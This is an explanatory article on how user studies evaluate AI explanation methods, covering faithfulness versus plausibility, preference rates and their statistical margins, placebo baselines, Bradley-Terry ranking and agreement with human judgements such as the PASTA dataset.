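# User studies of AI explanations: measuring preference, agreement with human judgement and success in diagnosing failures

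## What a user study of explanations measures

An AI system that sorts photographs or scores loan applications usually gives an output without reasons. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply those reasons with procedures called explanation methods. In a user study of such a method, researchers show participants some outputs with their explanations, ask them a question or give them a task, and record how they do. The meaning of the result depends heavily on the question or task.

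The classic example is a deliberately bad classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" everywhere else, whatever the animal's colour or pose. This link between snow and wolves is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers wanted to see whether explanations would help people notice the defect, and mostly they did. Colin, Fel and colleagues later repeated the case with many more participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021).

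An explanation of the misclassified husky can take several forms. A saliency map marks the regions of the image that most influenced the output, and here it should highlight the snow. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, produces something similar by altering the input in many small ways and fitting a simple model to how the output changes around that photograph. A concept-based explanation names features behind the output that people can understand, such as "snowy ground" or "pointed ears". An example-based explanation shows other pictures for comparison, such as similar photographs from the training set, or the same dog on grass with a note that the model would have labelled this version "husky". A written explanation gives the reasons in sentences, and large language models now write these about their own outputs.

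### Faithful, plausible, useful

A user might see two maps of the husky that a model misclassified as a wolf. One marks the snow, while the other marks the muzzle and ears and comes with a sentence about how typical these are of a wolf. The second map looks much better, but it is false because the model relied on the snow.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility that researchers still use. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The snow map is faithful but looks wrong because the model itself is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an explanation as "right about the model and wrong about the task".

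Real methods have produced maps with the same problem as the muzzle map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys whatever the network had learned. Some saliency methods, such as plain gradients, then gave different maps, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, gave nearly the same maps. Its output looked a lot like that of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. A crisp outline of the husky would look like evidence that the classifier uses the animal's shape, even though the method would produce nearly the same outline if the classifier had learned nothing.

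In an image-classification experiment, participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*).

Studies can also measure usefulness, which is whether an explanation helps a person do something, such as predict the model's behaviour, catch an error or repair a fault. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same property "actionability". A perfectly faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that consists of all the classifier's parameters, which would be complete but impossible for anyone to follow.

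Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the outputs with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions can be reconciled, because the highlights help only with deciding whether to accept an output. They would not help anyone repair the model, because deleting the highlighted words would mean deleting words at random.

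Researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people about it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers usually compute a substitute, for example by erasing the parts that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These substitutes rest on different assumptions, and the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating them as an open problem.

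Baer and colleagues simulated an AI so that they could set the faithfulness of its explanations exactly. They generated curves, each with a peak or a valley among random wiggles, and made the AI's answer depend only on that feature. Their 200 participants saw highlights covering 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the curve that determined the answer, and had to predict the answer. Participants who saw fully faithful highlights were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 54% at the 70% level and 53% at the 55% level (guessing would give 50%). The result at 85% was inconclusive. So faithfulness affects usefulness, but a good share of participants stayed near chance even in the fully faithful group.

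*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) combines all this in one definition, under which an explanation succeeds when the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful and suits the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. These conditions are useful to check when a study turns out badly, but the definition is too strict for someone looking for a model's defects. It would count the snow map as a failure because the model got the husky wrong, even though the map is exactly what that person needs to see.

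### Six questions to put to participants

A study can ask its participants any of these:

1. Which explanation do you prefer?
2. Does it match your own reasoning?
3. What will the model do next?
4. Is this output wrong?
5. What caused the failure?
6. What would fix it?

Preference and agreement are matters of opinion, but prediction and the measures after it have correct answers that researchers can score participants against.

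To measure preference, researchers show people two explanations side by side and report the preference rate, the share of comparisons that each one wins. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this binary forced choice. The preference rate shows which explanation people would rather look at, which is useful to product designers, but it shows nothing about the model. People could choose the muzzle map over the snow map every time, whichever feature the model relied on. Researchers can also easily skew the result by pairing an explanation with a weak rival. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found studies in which the rival explanation contained grammatical errors or logical flaws.

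Agreement with human reasoning is a measure of plausibility. Participants rate how reasonable an explanation seems, or researchers compare it with the regions and reasons that people marked. A high score shows that the explanation resembles a human one. It reflects the quality of the explanation method only if the model uses the same features as people do, and Colin and colleagues note that this is often untrue. If a model recognises a dog by the snow around it, a map that correctly highlights the snow would score close to zero against a human outline of the dog. The score also depends on whose reasoning is used. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms that a doctor would recognise as unsound. On a subjective task like spotting hate speech, people give different reasons for their decisions, so comparing explanations with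 one reference answer gives low scores to some good ones.

Prediction tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, someone who understands that the husky classifier relies on snow will predict "wolf" for any dog on a ski slope. In counterfactual simulation, the participant suggests a change to the input that would change the output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used 40 trials of each kind and counted a counterfactual trial as a success if the participant's edit to one attribute flipped the AI's prediction.

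Good predictions don't prove that a person understands the model correctly. In Baer and colleagues' fully faithful group, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have understood more than they wrote, since the shape of a curve is hard to put into words.

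Asking participants whether an output is wrong comes closest to the situation of someone who works with an AI system every day. It also reveals overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. The husky case shows two weaknesses of this question. First, a person who can tell a husky from a wolf sees that the label is wrong without any explanation, so a good score may not be due to the explanation. Second, the classifier labels a wolf in the snow correctly, but because of the snow. A participant could therefore judge every output correctly and never find out that the classifier ignores the animal.

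Researchers need to know the cause of a failure to judge whether participants have identified it, so Ribeiro and colleagues built the defect in on purpose. Diagnostic success is the share of cases in which a person identifies the cause correctly. Researchers also have to decide how deep a correct answer must go. The answer "snow" accounts for the output, but the root cause, meaning the fault or decision whose correction would have prevented the failure, is the choice of training photographs. Participants have to infer this, because no map of a single image displays it. A high score also does not show whether the same people would find a defect that nobody had planted.

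Repair is the most demanding of the six, and researchers can check a proposed repair by adding photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow, retraining the classifier, and testing it on new photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested repairs to a different classifier, which sorted texts on Christianity from texts on atheism and relied on words such as authors' names. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning looked at explanations and struck out words that the classifier shouldn't use. Over three rounds of deletion and retraining, with each person spending an average of 3.6 minutes per round, accuracy rose on web pages from outside the original data. This is solid evidence that the explanations were useful, but weaker evidence that the workers understood the classifier, because they only had to see that a word had nothing to do with religion.

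### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation has the system's intended users do the real task, for example doctors diagnosing patients. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so that lay people can take part and researchers can afford more of them. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. Researchers compute a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for kinds of model that had already passed tests with people, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

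*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an introduction to the field, cites the work of Ribeiro and colleagues as a good example of human-grounded evaluation. The husky experiment doesn't quite fit that description. Its task is simplified, but the participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, because lay people might not have known what a spurious correlation was.

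Most tests of explanation methods don't involve people. Suh and colleagues searched a database for papers on explainable AI, found 18,254, and counted 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation method on people. This figure is surely too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases like "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study". They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. Even at one in five, most explanation methods are published on the basis of computed scores, and the experiment with the curves suggests that such scores only loosely predict what people get out of an explanation.

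### How an experiment isolates the explanation

Some people will suspect the snow from the photographs alone, so researchers need a baseline condition to find out what the explanation adds. The baseline is a group, or a set of trials, in which people do the same task without the explanation being tested.

In a within-subjects design, the same people go through every condition. This needs fewer participants and cancels out the differences between sharp and careless ones. The husky experiment used this design, with students judging ten photographs without explanations and then the same ten with them. Because the explanations always came second, part of any improvement could have come from seeing the pictures again. In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each person to a single condition, which requires more participants. Colin and colleagues chose this design for their repetition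 of the experiment to rule out such learning effects.

Many studies collect opinions on a Likert scale, which typically has five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ratings are easy to collect, but they can differ from performance. In a study by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the participants who saw the least faithful highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but that group as a whole predicted its behaviour barely better than chance.

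Even with a proper baseline, people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. A study can control for this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The idea goes back to an experiment at a library copying machine, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked to jump the queue with a few pages. People agreed 60% of the time when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all.

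Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a mock nutrition app, with ten people in each of three groups. The placebo group read sentences like "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and reported about as much trust as the group with real explanations. The app also recommended a salad for someone who participants knew disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Groups of ten are far too small for firm conclusions, but with only the no-explanation group for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole effect to the real explanations.

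Later work makes the same complaint about baselines. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that studies commonly compare explanations with no explanation, and that some add uninformative or random explanations as an extra control. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing only with no explanation is flawed, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction.

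An easy way to make a convincing placebo is to reuse a written explanation from a different case, as in an experiment reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Participants judged how large a model's error was, and their accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo, differences too small to tell from chance. Confidence rose with both texts, although the placebo's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the chess-puzzle experiments that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes, however, people who received actionable explanations did significantly better on tests than people who received placebos.

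## Asking people which explanation they prefer

Preference studies are easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer. But a lot can go wrong before researchers count the choices, and the count is often less certain than it looks.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers first need to choose which images to show participants. Most explanation methods look sensible on some images and silly on others, so anyone who picks the images by hand can determine which method wins. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *CBX-Bench*, which compared three concept bottleneck models, classifiers that score an image for named concepts and compute the label from those scores. For each of three image collections, they drew 100 classes at random and then one image per class. Explanations tend to look better when the classifier is right, so they redrew the sample until each model's accuracy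 on it was within two percentage points of its accuracy on the full test set. All three models explained the same images, including some they had misclassified.

*ShapBPT* (2026) describes a much smaller study, in which 20 graduate students ranked four kinds of saliency map on four images (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench). This gave 80 rankings, but because they cover only four images, recruiting more students would not show how people would rank the maps on other images.

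The display should hide which method produced each explanation, and no method should always come first. In a study of automated fact-checking, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* used the neutral labels A, B and C and a fresh random order for every claim. Karadag and colleagues also had AI models compare the explanations, and swapping the two positions changed the preferred one in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human judges may be less affected by position, but shuffling takes little effort and stops a habit of picking the left-hand option from favouring one method.

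Participants also need a way to say they see no difference, because a forced choice between two useless explanations still produces a winner. Karadag and colleagues offered both "equally good" and "equally bad" as options. Three people, mostly students, judged each of 900 pairs. The majority verdict was a tie on 19.1% of the pairs, and all three judges agreed on only 31.4%. At least two judges agreed on 87.9%, but they would have done so on about 78% by choosing at random among A, B and a tie.

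The preference rate also depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose 100 comparisons end with 45 choices for A, 30 for B and 25 ties. A's preference rate is 60% if the researchers drop the ties, 57.5% if they split them equally, and 45% if they divide A's choices by all 100 comparisons. Any of these can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the researchers used.

Researchers could instead have people rate each explanation separately, but this is usually less sensitive. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) compared hierarchical and flat explanations of a robot's behaviour in group conversations. The separate ratings averaged 4.28 and 4.18, a difference too small to tell from chance. When participants saw the two side by side and could also answer "both" or "neither", they clearly preferred the hierarchical ones. Neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do. Side-by-side comparison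 can therefore detect a consistent but slight preference, and the preference rate alone doesn't measure how slight it is.

### Wording the question

Participants' choice between the snow map and the muzzle map of the misclassified husky can depend on what researchers ask. If asked which map is clearer, participants will probably judge by appearance and prefer a sharp outline to a blurry patch. If asked which is more helpful for deciding whether to trust the classifier, some will choose the snow map because it exposes the fault. If asked which matches their own reasoning, a clear majority will choose the muzzle map, since people recognise a wolf by its muzzle. All three questions yield a "preference rate", but the first measures legibility, the second perceived usefulness, and the third plausibility.

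Published studies differ in the criterion they ask participants to use. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), participants chose the explanation that they understood better. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), they chose the one that would be most useful as feedback to a loan customer. The short version told the customer that a request for $65,000 would also have succeeded, and the longer version added that this was because of a fair credit score. Participants chose the longer version 69% of the time, which is unsurprising because it contained everything in the short one plus a reason.

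When a question is worded vaguely, participants use their own criterion. The students in *ShapBPT* ranked maps from most to least helpful, but in later discussions they said they preferred maps for their clear and crisp presentation. This is worrying because Adebayo and colleagues found that one popular method produced much the same crisp outlines after they had erased what the network had learned.

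Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked about language and content separately and got different answers. They studied automated homes and offices, where devices follow rules and sometimes surprise the people inside. A causal explanation gives the reason for what happened, for example that the lights are at 70% because only one person is in the room. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to another result, for example that the lights would be at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. Seventeen participants, recruited through personal contacts, went through six confusing scenes and ranked the causal explanation, the counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

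The 102 rankings showed no clear preference. Participants put the causal explanation in first place a little more often than the counterfactual one, but they also put it in last place more often. On a final questionnaire, participants rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94). This may be partly due to the template that generated the counterfactuals, which produced awkward double negatives. Participants rated the content of counterfactual explanations slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53), but with 17 people that difference is too small to mean anything.

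Participants also tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they could act on the suggestion. However, the scenes where they preferred causal explanations came early in the session, so some of the difference may come from participants getting used to the format.

### The preference rate and its margin of error

Suppose 60 people judge 10 pairs each and choose method A in 390 of the 600 comparisons, a preference rate of 65%. Another 60 people would have given a somewhat different rate, and a confidence interval shows how different it could plausibly be. If all 600 choices are independent, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 600), or 0.0195. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (3.8 percentage points) in each direction, from 61% to 69%.

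But the choices are probably not independent, because each person made ten of them. Someone who likes heatmaps will tend to keep choosing them. In the extreme case, 39 people always choose A and 21 always choose B. A still gets 390 of the 600 choices, but the researchers have only 60 independent observations, one per person.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's choices are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than choices by different people, and 1 in the extreme case. With m choices per person, the variance of the preference rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

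design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For ten choices and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 3.8 points to 7.3, so the interval runs from 58% to 72%. The 600 choices carry about as much information as 162 independent ones.

Method A still wins in this example. If people had chosen it only 55% of the time, however, the simple margin would be 4.0 points and the corrected one 7.7, so the apparent win could easily be an even split. Spreading the same 600 choices over more people would narrow the corrected margin. With 120 people judging five pairs each, it would fall to 5.7 points at 65%.

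The choice of statistical test should depend on whether each person gives one answer or several. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* used binomial tests, which assume that choices are independent and are valid only when each person contributes a single choice to the test. *XSPLAIN* (2026) had each respondent rate three methods on the same item and used tests designed for repeated answers from the same person.

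Researchers can also use the bootstrap to estimate the margin without assuming a value for ρ. They randomly draw a new sample of people from the original sample, allowing repeats and keeping each person's answers together, and recompute the preference rate. After many thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) did this 100,000 times for a study with chess masters, and also resampled the pairs of explanations because a different set of positions might have changed the result. Of the 15 masters, 10 chose the BinProp method more often than the baseline. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give ten or more heads about 15% of the time, so the count of masters is weak evidence on its own.

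### Ranking several methods

With more than two methods, a plain preference rate depends on the opponents. A mediocre method looks good if it mostly meets bad ones. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each method a positive number, its strength, and assuming that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Many papers write the strengths as powers of e, as *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does, but the model is the same.

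If A beats B 65% of the time, then a is 1.86 times b. If B beats a third method C by the same margin, a is 3.45 times c, and the model predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time. Researchers can therefore place A and C on one scale even if few participants compared them directly.

Researchers fit the model by finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. One standard procedure starts with equal strengths and calculates how many wins each method would be expected to have. It then multiplies each strength by the ratio of actual to expected wins, and repeats both steps until the strengths barely change. The predicted choices depend only on the ratios between strengths, so one strength can be fixed at 1.

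The model can account for other influences on people's choices. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems that write data analyses, adds a term for people's preference for one position on the screen. The basic model cannot represent a circle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Circles can easily arise if people judge one pair by its looks and another by its content, so researchers should check the model's predictions against the actual results for each pair. The model doesn't correct for repeated choices by one person either, so its intervals need the same bootstrap over people.

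A single ranking can also hide differences between situations. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) used the Bradley-Terry model to rank three kinds of apology from a chatbot. Apologies that explained the error ranked first overall and for both factual errors and made-up facts, but people preferred an empathic apology when the chatbot had shown bias.

### The 2020 comparison of six methods

The best-known study of this kind is probably *How Can I Explain This to You?*, which Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. They ran four separate surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, covering classifiers of small photographs, tweet sentiment, spoken keywords and heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two randomly chosen explanations, and participants selected the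 one they thought was better. The researchers discarded people who answered too quickly or who failed 20% of the check questions, which left 4,970 answers from 455 people.

Five of the six methods mark or select parts of the input. LIME, Anchor and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs, while plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ also use its internal values. The sixth, ExMatchina, shows the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest to the input's. The figures below are the share of its pairwise comparisons that each method won, with the published 95% margins.

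| Data | Training examples (ExMatchina) | LIME | Anchor | SHAP | Saliency maps | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 89.6 ± 2.6% | 47.7 ± 4.5% | 38.9 ± 4.3% | 33.7 ± 4.3% | 39.4 ± 4.3% | 50.8 ± 4.5% |
| Text | 43.7 ± 3.9% | 70.4 ± 3.6% | 25.8 ± 3.5% | 59.9 ± 3.8% | – | – |
| Audio | 70.9 ± 4.7% | – | – | 34.7 ± 4.8% | 46.1 ± 5.1% | 48.1 ± 5.3% |
| Sensor (ECG) | 84.8 ± 2.5% | – | – | 32.8 ± 3.3% | 40.4 ± 3.5% | 42.0 ± 3.5% |

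Examples had the highest win rate on every type of data except text, where LIME did. A method's win rate also depends on which methods it is compared with. In the image row, Grad-CAM++ looks average at 50.8%, but methods compared with examples won only about 10% of those comparisons. If Grad-CAM++ did no better than that against examples, it must have won about 61% of its comparisons with the other four methods.

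The margins of error are too narrow because they were evidently calculated as if every answer were independent. Working backwards from them with the simple formula gives about 5,000 answers, which matches the actual total. On text, each person judged 12 pairs and saw each method in about six of them. If the same person's answers about a method had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, and the intervals would be roughly 65% to 76% for LIME and 54% to 66% for SHAP. LIME's lead on text is therefore less secure than it appears in the table. The lead of examples on images would hold even with a perfect correlation.

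Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the nearest training images, shown as examples, often matched the input in position, orientation and size, whereas the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to it. They also describe how a map might mark the sky as the reason for the label "airplane", when a person would rather see the airplane marked. As with the snow map, people may prefer another explanation because the map shows that the model relies on something odd. Examples avoid this risk, because a photograph of a similar airplane in a similar sky looks right whether the network used the wings or the sky.

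The published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020) raised much the same objection. One reviewer argued that the survey showed which explanations people agree with most, rather than how good the explanations were. Another asked whether the paper defined "better", and a third wondered whether different colours or a higher resolution would have changed the ratings. The reviewers also doubted that untrained people could judge explanations of heartbeat data. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against concluding that any method is inherently superior, and present the result as the preferences of non-experts.

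Experts may well have different preferences. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) reports that medical professionals preferred saliency maps to counterfactual displays because the maps corresponded more clearly to the way they read an ECG. This comparison did not include training examples, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 result, but it suggests that the 84.8% for heartbeats should not guide the design of a tool for cardiologists. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey about animal photographs in which respondents with experience of explanation methods favoured the method ProtoPNet, while those without it favoured ACE.

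### A small study with expert judges

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used expert judges in *CafGa*, but only four. CafGa is a tool for explaining a language model's answer by computing how much each piece of the input text influenced it. The user decides where each piece begins and ends, so that a phrase like "made it worth it" can stay whole. Ten people first made explanations with the tool. The judges, a separate group who had studied machine learning, then saw ten sets of three explanations. Each set had one explanation made with CafGa and two made by the automatic methods MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The judges picked the most helpful explanation in each set, which the researchers defined as the one that best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness. This is a much better question than asking which explanation is "better", but it still combines two criteria in one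 choice.

The explanations with human-chosen pieces won 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. With three options, guessing would give each method 33%, so 64% is a stronger result here than in a study with pairs. But the percentages are consistent with only 23, 10 and 3 choices out of 36, or about nine for each of the four judges. The margin of error on the 64% is 16 points if all the choices are independent, and about 29 points if each judge's choices have a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, the interval starts at 35%, barely above guessing. These formulas are rough for such a small group, and four people are too few to represent experts in general. All three wins for PartitionSHAP came from a single type of task. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge the small sample as a limitation.

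### People who disagree with the majority

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed answers collected in 2022 from 698 people, enough to look at differences between situations and between people. Each participant read one of six stories about an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival time or a film recommendation, and then ranked six written explanations shown in random order. One listed all the causes. The others compared the person the decision was about with a hypothetical self, with their own past, with someone who got the opposite result, or (in a short and a long version) with a similar person who got the same result.

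In this study, the complete explanation came first overall on each of five criteria: sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. Researchers and philosophers have often argued instead that people naturally want short, contrastive explanations, which tell them why one thing happened rather than another. Participants did find it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation, so a study that asked only which explanation was easier to take in would have ranked a different one first. But they thought the complete explanation helped them most to understand the decision.

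The refused loan was an exception. People liked the complete explanation less there than in the other stories, and preferred the hypothetical comparison ("You could have been granted a loan if...") and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, people liked a comparison with the person's own past trips about as much as the complete explanation.

The written comments show how much individuals differed. Fourteen people objected to any comparison with others, and on average they ranked the hypothetical comparison first and the complete explanation fourth. Seventeen liked being compared with typical or similar people, and they ranked the long comparison with a similar person first, while the fourteen ranked it fifth. These groups are small, and Ahn and colleagues formed them from what people chose to write, so they do not show how common each preference is. Another 135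 people gave the reason that an explanation included or left out a factor they already thought important, such as income for a loan. They were judging agreement with their own beliefs, although the researchers had asked for a preference. Such judgements also affect collections of human ratings and the automatic scores that researchers train on them.

An average can hide two groups with opposite preferences. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) analysed 131 responses about software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In the sixth scenario, the answers formed two peaks, one on each side of the scale, so a median or a preference rate near 50% would have made strong disagreement look like indifference.

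A clear overall preference can hide a minority who disagree in the same way. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), seventeen participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction an assistant suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a saliency map or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions leading to the suggestion). The researchers scripted all the explanations so that the quality of a particular explanation method would not affect the result. Participants preferred sentences to saliency maps and saliency maps to trees, and both differences were statistically significant. Yet 20% of participants ranked trees above saliency maps, so a designer who replaced trees with saliency maps based on the average would have given those people the format they liked less.

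Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking among 30 participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. In a second experiment, with 60 people, they tried fitting the format to the individual. After every junction, the assistant asked drivers whether they wanted more explanations of that kind. One version followed only these yes-or-no answers, while another also took into account which formats had led that driver into mistakes. The first version got more positive answers during the drive, but it seemed to do worse when people judged afterwards how well the assistant had suited their preferences. When researchers ask can therefore matter as well as how they word the question, particularly if the format people like is not the one that helps them most.

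## Scoring explanations by their match with human judgement

A preference rate applies only to the particular set of methods compared, so researchers have to recruit new judges for every new method. They can save much of that effort by scoring each explanation on how well it matches human judgement, because they can reuse people's marks on an image or train a program to predict people's ratings. These scores measure plausibility, although some papers present them as a measure of faithfulness.

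### Overlap with the regions people mark

In the simplest version, people mark the part of an image that justifies its label, or underline the words that justify the label of a text. Researchers then calculate how far the explanation covers the same ground, usually with a formula called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both the mark and the explanation / area in at least one of them

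A saliency map gives every pixel a value, while a human mark only includes or excludes each pixel, so researchers first choose a threshold and count only the map's pixels above it. Suppose a person marks 20 of the 100 squares in a photograph. In the map, 30 squares exceed the threshold, and 10 of these lie inside the person's mark. The two areas cover 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 squares, so the IoU is 10/40, or 0.25. A higher threshold can give the same explanation a different score. If only 12 squares exceed it, 8 of them inside the mark, the IoU rises to 8/24, or 0.33.

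Other measures do not use a threshold. The Pointing Game measures how often the saliency map's strongest pixel lies inside the marked region. *GLIMPSE* (2025) measures the rank correlation between the saliency map and a heatmap averaged from at least three people.

These measures can rank the same method first and last. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, scored six saliency methods on eight image collections. One task was to classify photographs as showing a man or a woman. With the network ResNet-18, integrated gradients had the highest average IoU of the six methods (0.344), but its strongest pixel fell inside the human mark least often (21% of the time). It also did worst on a test of faithfulness, in which the researchers copied the pixels that the map ranked highest onto a blank image and tracked the classifier's confidence. RISE, a method that covers random parts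 of the image and records how the output changes, had almost the same IoU (0.342) but did best on the faithfulness test.

The "human" marks are sometimes a substitute as well. For three of the eight collections, Zhang and colleagues used the outline of the whole object. One of these has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and a person explaining how they recognised a breed would probably point to something more specific than the whole animal. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". A map of fur texture helps answer the second question but would be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A low IoU may therefore mean only that the map and the person's marks relate to different questions.

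### Ratings of agreement: the PASTA dataset

Researchers can also show people a finished explanation and ask how closely it matches their own reasoning. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, did this on a much larger scale than the eight earlier datasets they list. Their PASTA dataset has 1,000 images, 250 from each of four collections, which cover indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments. They applied 20 explanation methods, 14 based on saliency and 6 on concepts, to several classifiers, and sampled about 21 explanations per image.

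Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. The first four covered whether it was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class themselves, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether many people could understand it regardless of age, gender, country or culture. For the last two, annotators saw the explanation again after the image was slightly or heavily altered, and rated how much the explanation had changed.

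This produced 633,000 ratings from only 24 people, all aged 19 to 37 and based in India. Each person must have rated about 4,400 explanations on average, although the paper reports 147. Training beforehand and weekly meetings during the work should make the ratings more consistent, but collecting more ratings from the same 24 people doesn't make the sample more representative.

On average, the annotators preferred saliency maps to concept-based explanations. Scores also depended heavily on the classifier. Maps from a method called FullGrad averaged 3.50 on the first question with one classifier, the highest of all, and 2.28 with another. Kazmierczak and colleagues report a preference for LIME and SHAP, which often appeared among individual annotators' twelve favourites, but the average scores for both were around the middle of the table, between 2.5 and 3.1.

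For almost every method, the average rating for "can be trusted" was within 0.02 points of the average for "how I would explain it", so annotators seem to have trusted an explanation about as much as they agreed with it. Fifteen annotators also drew boxes around the parts of the image that they thought supported the label. The ratings correlated somewhat with a saliency map's total intensity and with its intensity outside the box, but not with its intensity inside. Comparing an explanation with the regions people mark can therefore give a different result from asking people to rate it, even within the same group.

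### Predicting the ratings with a program

Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program, the PASTA score, to predict these ratings for new explanations. For a saliency map, the program feeds the image with the map laid over it into a vision-language model, a network that represents pictures and sentences as comparable lists of numbers. For a concept-based explanation, it feeds in a sentence made from the 15 most important concepts. A small network then computes a rating from these numbers and the predicted label.

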